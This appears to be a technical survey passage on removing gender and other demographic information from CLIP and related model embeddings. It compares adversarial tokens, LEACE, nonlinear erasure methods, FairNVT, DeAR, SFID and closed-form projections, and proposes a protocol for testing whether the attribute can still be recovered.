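Using five adversaries helped in all three cases, but never enough. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn its task. The best setting for one attribute was often a poor one for another. Picking the best of five results also makes performance look better than it is.

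When the positive tweets came mostly from one racial group and the negative ones from the other, an attacker could still predict race 10.6 points above chance against an encoder trained with a standard adversary. Larger adversaries raised this to between 13.8 and 19.4 points, and using five adversaries lowered it to 8.6.

### Why the adversary fails while the attribute remains

Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had the same size and inputs as the adversary, so those factors can't explain why it did better. It probably did better because it trained on fixed embeddings, while the adversary had to follow an encoder that kept changing. An adversary that is a few updates behind can score 50% on embeddings that an up-to-date one would separate. Resetting the adversary's weights every few epochs didn't help, so the lag isn't easy to fix during training. Among the token methods, UP5 is especially prone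 to this lag because it updates its adversary so rarely.

An adversary can also be too simple. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that, in experiments on chest X-rays, nonlinear classifiers detected demographic information that linear ones missed. Across three versions of training against several adversaries, new classifiers predicted the demographic attribute with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.77, compared with 0.96 without debiasing. The small adversary used with CLIP is probably large enough for its ten inputs. Capacity matters more in recommender models, where the adversary's input is an embedding with hundreds of entries.

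The main weakness in CLIP is that the adversary receives only ten similarity scores for each image. These scores are linear measurements of an image embedding with 512 entries, so at least 502 independent directions in the embedding have no effect on them. The adversary cannot detect gender information along those directions, but that information can still affect the scores for an eleventh query. The adversary's failure is therefore evidence only about the ten queries. Berg and colleagues' tests with other adjectives extend that evidence to similar queries, but not to an attacker that reads the unchanged image embeddings directly.

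Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same problem in word vectors debiased without an adversary. One method removed each neutral word's component along the direction from "she" to "he", and another concentrated gender in a single coordinate that users could drop. When Gonen and Goldberg clustered the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two groups without labels, the groups matched the words' original gender bias with 92.5% accuracy for the first method and 85.6% for the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively. Words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" had lost their link to "she" but were still close to each other.

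Stopping training at a favourable moment can make any of these failures harder to notice. The adversary's accuracy fluctuates during training, and an engineer who stops when it is lowest may have picked a lucky epoch or one where accuracy has fallen below chance. Elazar and Goldberg count distance from 50% in both directions, because reversing the predictions of an adversary with 43% accuracy gives 57%. Bias scores fluctuate too, and an epoch chosen for its low score on one set of photographs will tend to do worse on another.

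Tokens may have one advantage over a trainable encoder. They have so few trainable parameters that they are less able to hide gender from one particular adversary while leaving it detectable by others. But they are also less able to remove gender, so an attacker may well recover more of it.

### What a proof of erasure covers

Some methods avoid the game between model and adversary altogether. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give a formula that provably prevents every linear classifier from predicting an attribute better than a constant guess. They prove that this holds exactly when every group z has the same average embedding:

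E[X | Z = z] = E[X]

A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average embedding. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, variation around that average output can only raise the expected loss. If the groups have the same average embedding, the classifier therefore can't do better than giving every input the same output.

LEACE changes the embeddings as little as possible, in mean squared distance, while meeting this condition:

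r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W rescales the embeddings so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute (only one if there are two groups), and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The calculation requires labelled embeddings, but it doesn't use gradient descent or an adversary that could lag or stop early.

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear attackers. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and each person's embedding is a single number. Half the men are at −1, half are at 1, and all the women are at 0. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns to output 50% for everyone, but an attacker that squares the number identifies every person correctly. Even the linear rule "call everyone above 0.5 a man" is right for 75% of people. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns convex losses, because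 accuracy isn't a convex loss.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession narrowed from 19.8 to 8.4 points. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap widened to 15.8 points.

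The proof allows this too, because it covers the population as a whole and not the people within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why hiding an attribute across a population can expose it within a group. Suppose that 90% of the men and 10% of the women have a disease, and that a diagnostic score averages 1 for sick people and 0 for healthy ones. The men then average 0.9 and the women 0.1. An eraser could equalize these averages by lowering every man's score by 0.8. But sick men would then average 0.8 below sick women, so anyone who knew the diagnosis could use the score to infer gender. The paper proves that such leakage is unavoidable with linear scores if the attribute and the task are associated and the embeddings keep a linear signal for the task.

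He and colleagues applied LEACE to four frozen image encoders, including CLIP, using 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. In all four, attackers could still recover the erased attribute among people with the same task label. They also note that LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, because group averages in new data will differ slightly. Their variant equalises the group averages within each task class instead. On chest X-rays, it restored most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, with similar leakage of the attribute within each diagnosis.

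### Erasure against nonlinear attackers

Proving that no attacker can recover the attribute is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, unless the eraser also destroys useful information. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a function that guarantees perfect erasure, but only if the embeddings take finitely many values and their distribution is known. That distribution may be hard to estimate from little data. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), Saillenfest and Lemberger called the general problem "largely" open.

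In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained several kinds of nonlinear attacker to recover the erased attribute and reported the accuracy of the best one. In their main comparisons, this attacker scored 8 to 14 points above the majority-class rate (the accuracy of always guessing the larger group) against the best earlier methods, but close to that rate against their own method, Obliviator. Obliviator repeatedly trains small networks on the embeddings to reduce HSIC, a measure of dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only if two variables are independent.

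Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also minimise HSIC, but add a decoder that must reconstruct the original embedding from the erased one and the gender label. Because the decoder gets gender from the label, the erased embedding only has to keep the other information. On biographies, when attackers' accuracy on gender was near chance, at about 56%, a classifier could still predict profession from their erased BERT embeddings with 74% accuracy. Profession accuracy with the method of Akbari and colleagues was 56%, or 61% when that method also used profession labels.

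Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together would remove gender and nothing else. They don't prove that training reaches either condition. They also assume that everything else in the embedding is independent of gender, which is false for biographies if some professions employ mostly women. They acknowledge that this assumption is idealised, and in simulations small departures from it did little harm.

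### FairNVT: what a failed attacker can miss

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) debiases a frozen vision transformer with adapters instead of learnable tokens. One set of adapters produces an embedding for the task, such as recognising a smile, and another produces an embedding for the sensitive attribute. *FairNVT* adds random noise to the sensitive embedding, joins it to the task embedding, and gives the combined vector to the classifier.

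To test for leakage, they freeze everything and train a new attacker with the same design as the task classifier until its training accuracy stops improving. They then measure its accuracy on test photographs from CelebA. The table also gives balanced accuracy, the average of the attacker's accuracy on each group, for which any constant guess scores 50%:

| Input to the attacker | Gender, accuracy | Gender, balanced | Age, accuracy | Age, balanced |
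|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task embedding | 68.3% | 68.6% | 74.6% | 60.4% |
| Sensitive embedding, no noise | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| Sensitive embedding with noise | 51.7% | 50.2% | 63.1% | 50.1% |
| Combined vector | 52.1% | 51.7% | 67.6% | 53.2% |
| Combined vector, attacker with ten hidden layers | 52.4% | 51.1% | 68.3% | 53.6% |
| Combined vector, noise averaged over 50 draws | 92.5% | 92.3% | 85.9% | 76.3% |

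The combined vector contains the task embedding unchanged, so an attacker that ignored the noisy half would reach 68.3% for gender. The 52.1% that suggested near-perfect erasure probably reflects the difficulty of training on noise, which adding layers didn't solve. Several attackers can therefore score low even when a simpler test finds the information.

The accuracy figures should also be compared with the majority-class rates. In CelebA, 57% of the photographs have the more common gender label and 77% have the more common age label. An attacker with 67.6% accuracy for age therefore does worse than always guessing the more common label, although its balanced accuracy is slightly above chance.

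Because the noise is random, an attacker who can submit the same photograph repeatedly can average it away. Averaging fifty outputs reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of about seven, and the attacker's accuracy for gender rises to 92.5%. Learned tokens give the same output for a photograph every time, so averaging doesn't help against them.

### A test protocol for learned tokens

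These experiments suggest a test that an engineer could run on any of the token methods:

1. **Separate the people.** Use different people to train the tokens, train the attackers, choose among the attackers and run the final test. He and colleagues split their data this way, by person or patient, so an attacker can't succeed by recognising individuals. Choose the stopping point before looking at the final test.
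2. **Train fresh attackers of several sizes.** Include logistic regression, a copy of the adversary and some larger networks, and train each until it stops improving on the data reserved for choosing attackers. Report the test result of the one that did best there. Run the same attackers on the original encoder, to confirm that they can find the attribute when it is present.
3. **Attack everything that later software will receive.** For CLIP, this means the scores for the training queries, the scores for queries that training never used, and the image embeddings. For a recommender with a decoder, it means every vector the decoder can read. Also test the parts of a combined vector separately, and repeat the attack among people with the same task label.
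4. **Repeat with several seeds.** Retrain the tokens as well as the attackers, and report the spread. With 10,000 test cases, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a point from sampling alone. With 400 cases, it is 2.5 points.
5. **Print the majority-class rate beside every score.** Without it, readers can't interpret scores such as PFRec's for gender. Add balanced accuracy and a measure of feature quality, since collapsed features would pass all the other tests.

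The attackers train on stored outputs, so they need little compute. Retraining the tokens takes most of it. For CLIP, five seeds would take about 15 hours on one GPU.

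## Later tests on CLIP and methods without learned tokens

Berg and colleagues measured how their tokens affected bias on cropped faces. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with several others, including the tokens, on everyday photographs. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the tokens reduced gender skew by about a third on one collection and barely changed it on another. The tokens also made CLIP worse at finding the right photograph in both collections.

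### The tokens on everyday photographs

Lian and colleagues took photographs from Flickr30K that show a single person and have a caption containing a word such as "man" or "girl". They read the person's gender from the caption, replaced the word with "person" and used the new caption as a query. This gave them 3,079 pairs of captions and photographs. They also took 1,368 pairs from COCO with human labels for gender and skin tone, and measured skew over the four combinations. The desired share of each group is its share of the collection, so having more men than women in the collection doesn't count as bias in itself.

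| Model | Photographs | MaxSkew@1000, before and after | Recall@5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Flickr30K | 0.203 to 0.129 | 91.0% to 87.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | COCO | 0.134 to 0.128 | 83.8% to 77.2% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Flickr30K | 0.186 to 0.154 | 78.5% to 74.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | COCO | 0.133 to 0.122 | 71.4% to 66.5% |
| BLIP, another image-text model | Flickr30K | 0.183 to 0.128 | 93.9% to 86.4% |
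| BLIP | COCO | 0.151 to 0.129 | 93.9% to 90.4% |

The change on COCO with ViT-L/14 is about as large as the spread that Lian and colleagues report from resampling the test data, so it could be chance. Skew also has little room to change on this collection. If each of the 1,368 pairs has its own photograph, the top 1,000 results make up 73% of the collection. No group's share of the results can then exceed 1.368 times its share of the collection, which caps MaxSkew at ln 1.368 = 0.313.

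The fall in recall, which occurred in all six tests, is harder to excuse. The queries all use the word "person", so the tokens can't have lowered recall by hiding a gender that the query asked for. In 2022, tokens trained on both losses had raised Flickr recall above plain CLIP's, with the help of Flickr captions in training. The published tokens have 512 numbers each, while the text encoder of ViT-L/14 needs 768, so Lian and colleagues must have trained new ones. They don't say which losses they used. Tokens trained on the adversarial loss alone had reduced ViT-B/16's recall by a quarter, so the smaller drops here suggest that Lian and colleagues included the contrastive loss.

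Lian and colleagues blame the training data. They argue that the tokens transfer poorly to full-body photographs with varied backgrounds because they are trained on face datasets such as FairFace. This explanation is plausible, but the other methods' results only partly support it.

### A learned correction to the image embeddings

The tokens leave the embeddings of photographs alone. Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, in *DeAR*, changed the image side instead. They froze CLIP and trained one linear layer that computes a correction R(e) from each image embedding e. The debiased embedding is the sum of the two:

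e′ = e + R(e)

The training resembles Berg and colleagues' method in that it adjusts the correction to raise the error of a classifier, which here predicts race, gender and age. But Seth and colleagues first train this classifier on 86,700 FairFace photographs and then freeze it. This avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, but the classifier can't adapt to the correction. Two further terms in the loss keep e′ close to e and lower the classifier's confidence. Seth and colleagues added the confidence term because raising the error alone made the classifier switch from one label to another. Berg and colleagues' objective also permits this overshooting.

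In Seth and colleagues' own tests on FairFace with CLIP ViT-B/32, their correction reduced gender MaxSkew@1000 from 0.29 to 0.17 for flattering captions and from 0.36 to 0.14 for unflattering ones. ImageNet accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.8%. Accuracy at recognising facial expressions fell further, from 43.8% to 39.6%, as one might expect from a correction trained on faces. They also collected 4,934 photographs of people in recognisable settings. On these, gender MaxSkew@100 fell only from 0.13 to 0.10 for flattering captions and from 0.24 to 0.22 for unflattering ones.

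DeAR probably doesn't remove much information. CLIP's image encoder ends in a matrix multiplication. For encoders like this, DeAR adds no activation function, so the debiased embedding e′ is a linear function of the original embedding e. Unless training produces a matrix that can't be inverted, another linear layer can turn e′ back into e exactly, and a newly trained attacker could then recover gender as well as before. Seth and colleagues show two-dimensional plots in which the groups overlap after debiasing, but such plots can't rule out this recovery. The correction can still change which photographs score highest for a query.

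### Projecting gender out of the query

In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) describe the attribute in words, with prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and remove the directions of these prompts' embeddings from each query's embedding. This requires no photographs or labels. Their projection matrix, P₀, has the same form as the one Cui and colleagues built from their probes' weights.

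A few prompts describe gender imprecisely, so Chuang and colleagues calibrate the projection with pairs that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If S is the set of pairs, with embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ, the calibrated matrix is

P = P₀ · ( I + (λ / |S|) · Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ )⁻¹

For a single pair of embeddings a distance ℓ apart, the second factor divides the component along their difference by 1 + λℓ². Chuang and colleagues set λ to 1,000, so for ℓ = 0.5 the divisor is 251 and almost none of that component remains.

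Calibration helped in their test of hair-colour recognition on CelebA with ViT-L/14. Plain CLIP was 14.9 points less accurate on the worst combination of gender and hair colour than on average. The plain projection widened this gap to 15.9 points, and the calibrated projection narrowed it to 10.1.

In image search, the method's results depend on the model. In Chuang and colleagues' tests on FairFace, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.206 to 0.102 with ViT-B/32, but only from 0.206 to 0.200 with ViT-L/14. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* reports that with ViT-B/16, the method reduced gender skew from 0.218 to 0.161 but increased age skew from 0.657 to 0.777. The method needs no labelled photographs for training, but an engineer would still need some to check whether it worked.

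### Replacing fifty dimensions

*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) proposed SFID, a method closer to CLIP-clip. SFID trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict gender from embeddings and selects the 50 dimensions that the trees rely on most. Unlike CLIP-clip, which ranks dimensions one at a time, the trees can also use combinations of dimensions.

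SFID then replaces the values in those dimensions with their averages over examples whose gender the forest could not predict with confidence. This keeps the embedding at its original length, so captioning programs and image generators that expect a fixed number of inputs still work. Jung and colleagues fit the image side on FairFace and the text side on short biographies.

For image search, the choice of replacement value should matter little. Every image gets the same constant in a given dimension, so the constant adds the same amount to each image's dot product with the query. It can change the ranking only by changing the vectors' lengths. Yet in a test on XVLM, Jung and colleagues found a skew of 0.041 when they used their averages as replacements and 0.223 when they used zeros. The untreated model's skew was 0.446 in that test and 0.236 in their main one, so the measure seems to vary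 too much between samples for one comparison to show whether the choice matters.

Jung and colleagues ran their main test on Flickr30K with CLIP ViT-B/32. SFID lowered skew in the top 100 results from 0.172 to 0.074, while Recall@5 fell from 83.1% to 82.7%. DeAR lowered skew to 0.139 and the calibrated projection lowered it to 0.150. These differences in skew are uncertain too, since the standard deviations over ten subsets lie between 0.06 and 0.11. The researchers also applied DeAR to the image generator SDXL, which then drew almost everyone as the same gender, even when the prompt specified the other one.

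### Images and texts together, and the ABLE score

*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* observes that CLIP's image and text encoders have different biases. In association tests, the image embeddings linked men with careers and women with family to a statistically significant degree. The clearest biases in the text embeddings concerned race and the link between gender and science. CLIP-clip deletes the same dimensions from both the image and text embeddings, which makes sense only if the bias is in the same dimensions in each.

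The method trains a small module on top of frozen CLIP to estimate the biased part of an image or text embedding, then subtracts that part. One loss trains the module to make an image's biased part and its caption's biased part similar to the same recent examples. The other loss uses counterfactual captions. Half the time, it replaces a caption such as "a photo of a female dancer" with "a photo of a male dancer". After debiasing, either version must match images the way the original caption did. This pushes the embeddings of the two versions together and discourages the module from removing the information that the person is a dancer.

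These are the developers' own results for gender with ViT-B/16. They trained the module on FairFace, and they did not test the 2022 tokens:

| Method | MaxSkew, FairFace | MaxSkew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy | ABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.3% | 73.9 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.478 | 68.0% | 77.6 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.161 | 0.460 | 65.1% | 73.8 |
| Joint debiasing | 0.080 | 0.446 | 68.1% | 78.4 |

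Joint debiasing removed almost two thirds of the skew on faces but only 7% of the skew on FACET, whose photographs show whole people. This fits the view that training on faces transfers poorly, but the projection, which uses no faces, did no better on FACET. If FACET contains more men than women, a target of 50% would also give a random ordering a high score.

The counterfactual captions produced most of the reduction in skew. Skew on FairFace was 0.167 without them and 0.095 without the alignment step. Alignment mattered more for race, where leaving it out raised skew from 0.353 to 0.492.

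The last column combines quality and bias in one number, the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and e^(−MaxSkew):

ABLE = 2 / ( 1/accuracy + 1/e^(−MaxSkew) )

The term e^(−MaxSkew) is the desired share of the most over-represented group divided by its actual share, so it equals 1 for a balanced list. For joint debiasing it is e^(−0.080) = 0.923, and its harmonic mean with 0.681 is 0.784, or 78.4 on the table's scale.

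Applying the formula to Berg and colleagues' 2022 figures gives 73.2 for plain CLIP, 77.0 for tokens trained on both losses and 76.5 for CLIP-clip with 22 dimensions deleted. Tokens trained on the adversarial loss alone score 69.0, so they made CLIP worse by this measure. The two studies used different queries, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the 78.4 above.

ABLE has a weakness as a measure of debiasing, because it rises with any gain in accuracy. In the same tests, ViT-L/14 without debiasing scores 79.1, higher than the debiased ViT-B/16, even though its gender skew on FairFace is more than twice as large.

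### Removing part of the attribute by formula

Lian and colleagues project out the difference between a male and a female prototype, rather than whole prompts. They argue that the embedding of "a photo of a female doctor" contains "doctor" as well as "female", so projecting it out of a query about doctors removes part of what the user asked for. For each query, a language model writes several male and several female versions. The method averages the embeddings in each set and scales the result to length 1, which gives one prototype per group. Subtracting one prototype from the other cancels most of what the two have in common.

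They also remove only part of what lies along this difference. Take an embedding e of length 1. Write p for the length of its component along the attribute direction and q for the length of the rest, so that p² + q² = 1. The debiased embedding u also has length 1 and lies in the plane of these two components. If α is the length of its attribute component, the rest has length √(1 − α²). The method balances two losses:

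leakage: α

similarity loss: 1 − u · e = 1 − αp − q√(1 − α²)

At α = p nothing has changed, so leakage is at its highest and the similarity loss is 0. At α = 0 the attribute component is gone and the similarity loss is 1 − q. Each loss is then divided by its maximum, so that both run from 0 to 1. As α grows from 0 to p, one rises and the other falls, and the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

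α / p = ( 1 − αp − q√(1 − α²) ) / (1 − q)

With E = p + (1 − q)/p, this rearranges to

q√(1 − α²) = 1 − αE

Squaring both sides and using 1 − q² = p² gives a quadratic equation,

(E² + q²)α² − 2Eα + p² = 0

whose smaller root is the solution:

α = ( E − q√(E² − p²) ) / (E² + q²)

The larger root comes from squaring and doesn't satisfy the original conditions.

Suppose p = 0.30. Then q = 0.954 and E = 0.30 + 0.046/0.30 = 0.454. The formula gives α = (0.454 − 0.954 × 0.340) / (0.206 + 0.910) = 0.116, so the method has removed 61% of the attribute component. The similarity loss is 0.018, which is 39% of the 0.046 loss from removing the whole component.

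These percentages hardly depend on the embedding. When p is small, the similarity loss is close to (p − α)²/2 and its maximum is close to p²/2. With x = α/p, the condition becomes x = (1 − x)², which gives x = 0.38. Even at p = 0.60, x rises only to 0.40. In practice, the method therefore shrinks the attribute component to about two fifths of its length, and a linear attacker could still find what remains.

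Lian and colleagues prove that debiasing changes the score between an image and a text by at most

√(2 · similarity loss of the image) + √(2 · similarity loss of the text)

If both have p = 0.30, the bound is 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. This is loose for CLIP. In an example from Seth and colleagues, two photographs score 0.239 and 0.241 for "photo of a doctor", so a change far smaller than 0.38 could reverse their order. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the geometry of the embeddings but not recall or accuracy.

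Image generation provides the clearest case for partial removal. Lian and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts that specify a gender, such as "a photo of a male dentist", and counted how often the picture matched. On the five types of prompt they checked by hand, the rate was 75.4% for the original model, 53.4% with the plain projection and 74.6% with their method. For prompts that don't specify a gender, the two methods reduced imbalance by about the same amount.

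The method needs no training, but a language model must write the prompts for each new query. The attribute direction also depends on the query, so it seems that a search engine would have to readjust its stored image embeddings for every search.

### The methods side by side

Lian and colleagues ran most of these methods on the same photographs with ViT-L/14:

| Method | MaxSkew, Flickr30K | Recall@5, Flickr30K | MaxSkew, COCO | Recall@5, COCO |
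|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 0.203 | 91.0% | 0.134 | 83.8% |
| Two learned tokens | 0.129 | 87.2% | 0.128 | 77.2% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 87.7% | 0.099 | 76.1% |
| SFID | 0.136 | 86.8% | 0.132 | 77.4% |
| Calibrated projection | 0.143 | 85.3% | 0.138 | 75.2% |
| Closed-form method | 0.118 | 90.4% | 0.101 | 81.1% |

The closed-form method keeps the most recall on both collections, and its skew is close to the lowest. Its developers ran this test themselves, and they calculated the spreads by resampling the photographs, without retraining the tokens. SFID lost far more recall in this test than in Jung and colleagues' tests on a smaller CLIP model.

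CLIP-clip, an older method, had less skew than the learned tokens on both collections. Its recall was half a point higher on Flickr30K and about a point lower on COCO. The tokens therefore did not keep the clear lead in Flickr recall that Berg and colleagues had found.

The comparison also weakens the explanation that face datasets caused the problem. CLIP-clip needs labelled images too, and it cut the skew on COCO by a quarter. So did FairerCLIP, which trains a network to make CLIP's embeddings less dependent on the attribute. Lian and colleagues list it among the methods that learn from faces, but its skew on COCO was 0.102. The calibrated projection uses no photographs and came last. There are other possible causes. The COCO test counts combinations of gender and skin tone, and FairFace has labels for race but none for skin tone. The adversarial training also used only ten queries like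 "a photo of a smart person", which have little in common with COCO captions such as one about surfing.

Lian and colleagues mistakenly list the tokens among the methods that debias both images and texts. The tokens change only the text queries, and the error matters because Lian and colleagues argue that debiasing both sides is necessary. When they applied their own closed-form method to the texts alone, skew on Flickr30K was 0.133, about the same as the tokens' 0.129. Most of the closed-form method's advantage in skew therefore seems to come from debiasing the images as well.

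Fully removing the gender component from either the query or the photograph would keep it from affecting the search score, because the score multiplies the two components. But the closed-form method leaves about 39% of the component on each side it treats, so treating one side leaves about 39% of the gendered part of the score, and treating both leaves about 15% (0.39 × 0.39).

### Debiasing only some queries

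In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) decide for each query whether to debias, because some queries, such as one about a mountain, need no gender correction. They find the best match y for the query, then compare the query's score with y to the average score of a set of attribute prompts with y. If the query's score is less than 0.02 above that average, they take the match to depend on demographics and switch debiasing on.

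The method then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weights of the encoder that handles the query. A larger CLIP model supplies a reward for good matches. When debiasing is on, the method also penalizes candidates from groups over-represented among the top 1,024. After the query, it restores the original weights.

Han and colleagues compared this gate with debiasing every query and with debiasing none. Their figures match those they give elsewhere for age on UTKFace with ViT-B/16:

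| When the method debiases | MaxSkew | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP, no updates | 0.421 | 68.3% |
| Never, updates for better matches only | 0.604 | 70.4% |
| Every query | 0.149 | 54.0% |
| Only when the gate is on | 0.151 | 70.4% |

Debiasing everything lowered accuracy by more than 16 points, and the gate avoided that loss with almost no increase in skew. Most of the accuracy gain over plain CLIP came from something other than the gate. In a separate test for gender, accuracy rose to 70.4% with the larger reward model but only to 68.7% with one the same size as the debiased model. Skew fell equally with both.

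The gate switched on for 99.9% of queries on UTKFace and for 0.1% on ImageNet. This is an easy test, because one dataset contains faces and the other mostly animals and objects. Queries about people are harder when their results should stay unchanged, as with Berg and colleagues' "19th century dockworker". The best match for that query would probably be a photograph of a man, which may well resemble the attribute prompts enough to switch debiasing on. The gate seems better suited to detecting whether a query concerns people than whether its results should be balanced.

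*SANER*, by Hirota and colleagues, uses a simpler rule, which Han and colleagues describe as correcting only texts that don't mention the attribute. "A woman repairing a bicycle" would therefore keep its meaning. SANER also learns its correction without attribute labels on photographs. The dockworkers query would still be a problem, because it doesn't mention gender and so would be corrected.

Han and colleagues' version of selective debiasing is slow. A query takes 4.5 milliseconds with plain CLIP, 111 with the gate off and 467 with it on. A learned token adds almost no time to a query, and an engineer could put a similar gate in front of it, though none of these studies has tried that.

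### Splitting the embedding for a classifier

Where a classifier follows the encoder, an engineer can also decide which parts of the embedding it may use. *FairSplit* makes this choice for every dimension while it trains both the network that produces the embedding and the classifier that reads it. It compares how much the values vary among examples with the same label, V_label, with how much they vary among members of the same group, V_group:

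b = V_group / (V_label + V_group)

The classifier can use a dimension only if b is above 0.5. Suppose the task is to recognise smiles without relying on gender. If a dimension has a variance of 0.6 among people with the same expression and 0.9 among people of the same gender, b is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, so the classifier can use it. If the two variances were 0.9 and 0.5, b would be 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.36. The dimension would then follow gender more closely than smiling, and *FairSplit* would move it to a separate "sensitive space" that the classifier never receives.

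This choice alone doesn't make the remaining dimensions independent of gender, since each may still carry a little information about it. A second loss therefore reduces the dependence between the retained dimensions and the attribute without an adversary. It lowers their HSIC, a measure of dependence that Akbari and colleagues also use, and raises HSIC between the sensitive space and the attribute so that the information can be encoded there instead.

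*FairSplit* comes with a proof that limits the gap between groups. For a linear classifier with K classes, whose weights are at most B in size, and d retained dimensions,

gap ≤ c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC

The gap here is the largest distance between two groups' average outputs, before the classifier assigns a label. If HSIC is 0, so is the gap. The theorem uses a linear version of HSIC, which reflects only differences between group averages, much like the condition behind LEACE. Training uses a version that can also detect nonlinear dependence.

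The bound is loose at realistic values, especially when one group is small. The proof guarantees only that c is at most √2 divided by the smallest group's share of the data, which is 2.8 for two groups of equal size and 71 if one group makes up 2% of the data. With two classes and 100 retained dimensions, √(K · d) multiplies the bound by another 14.
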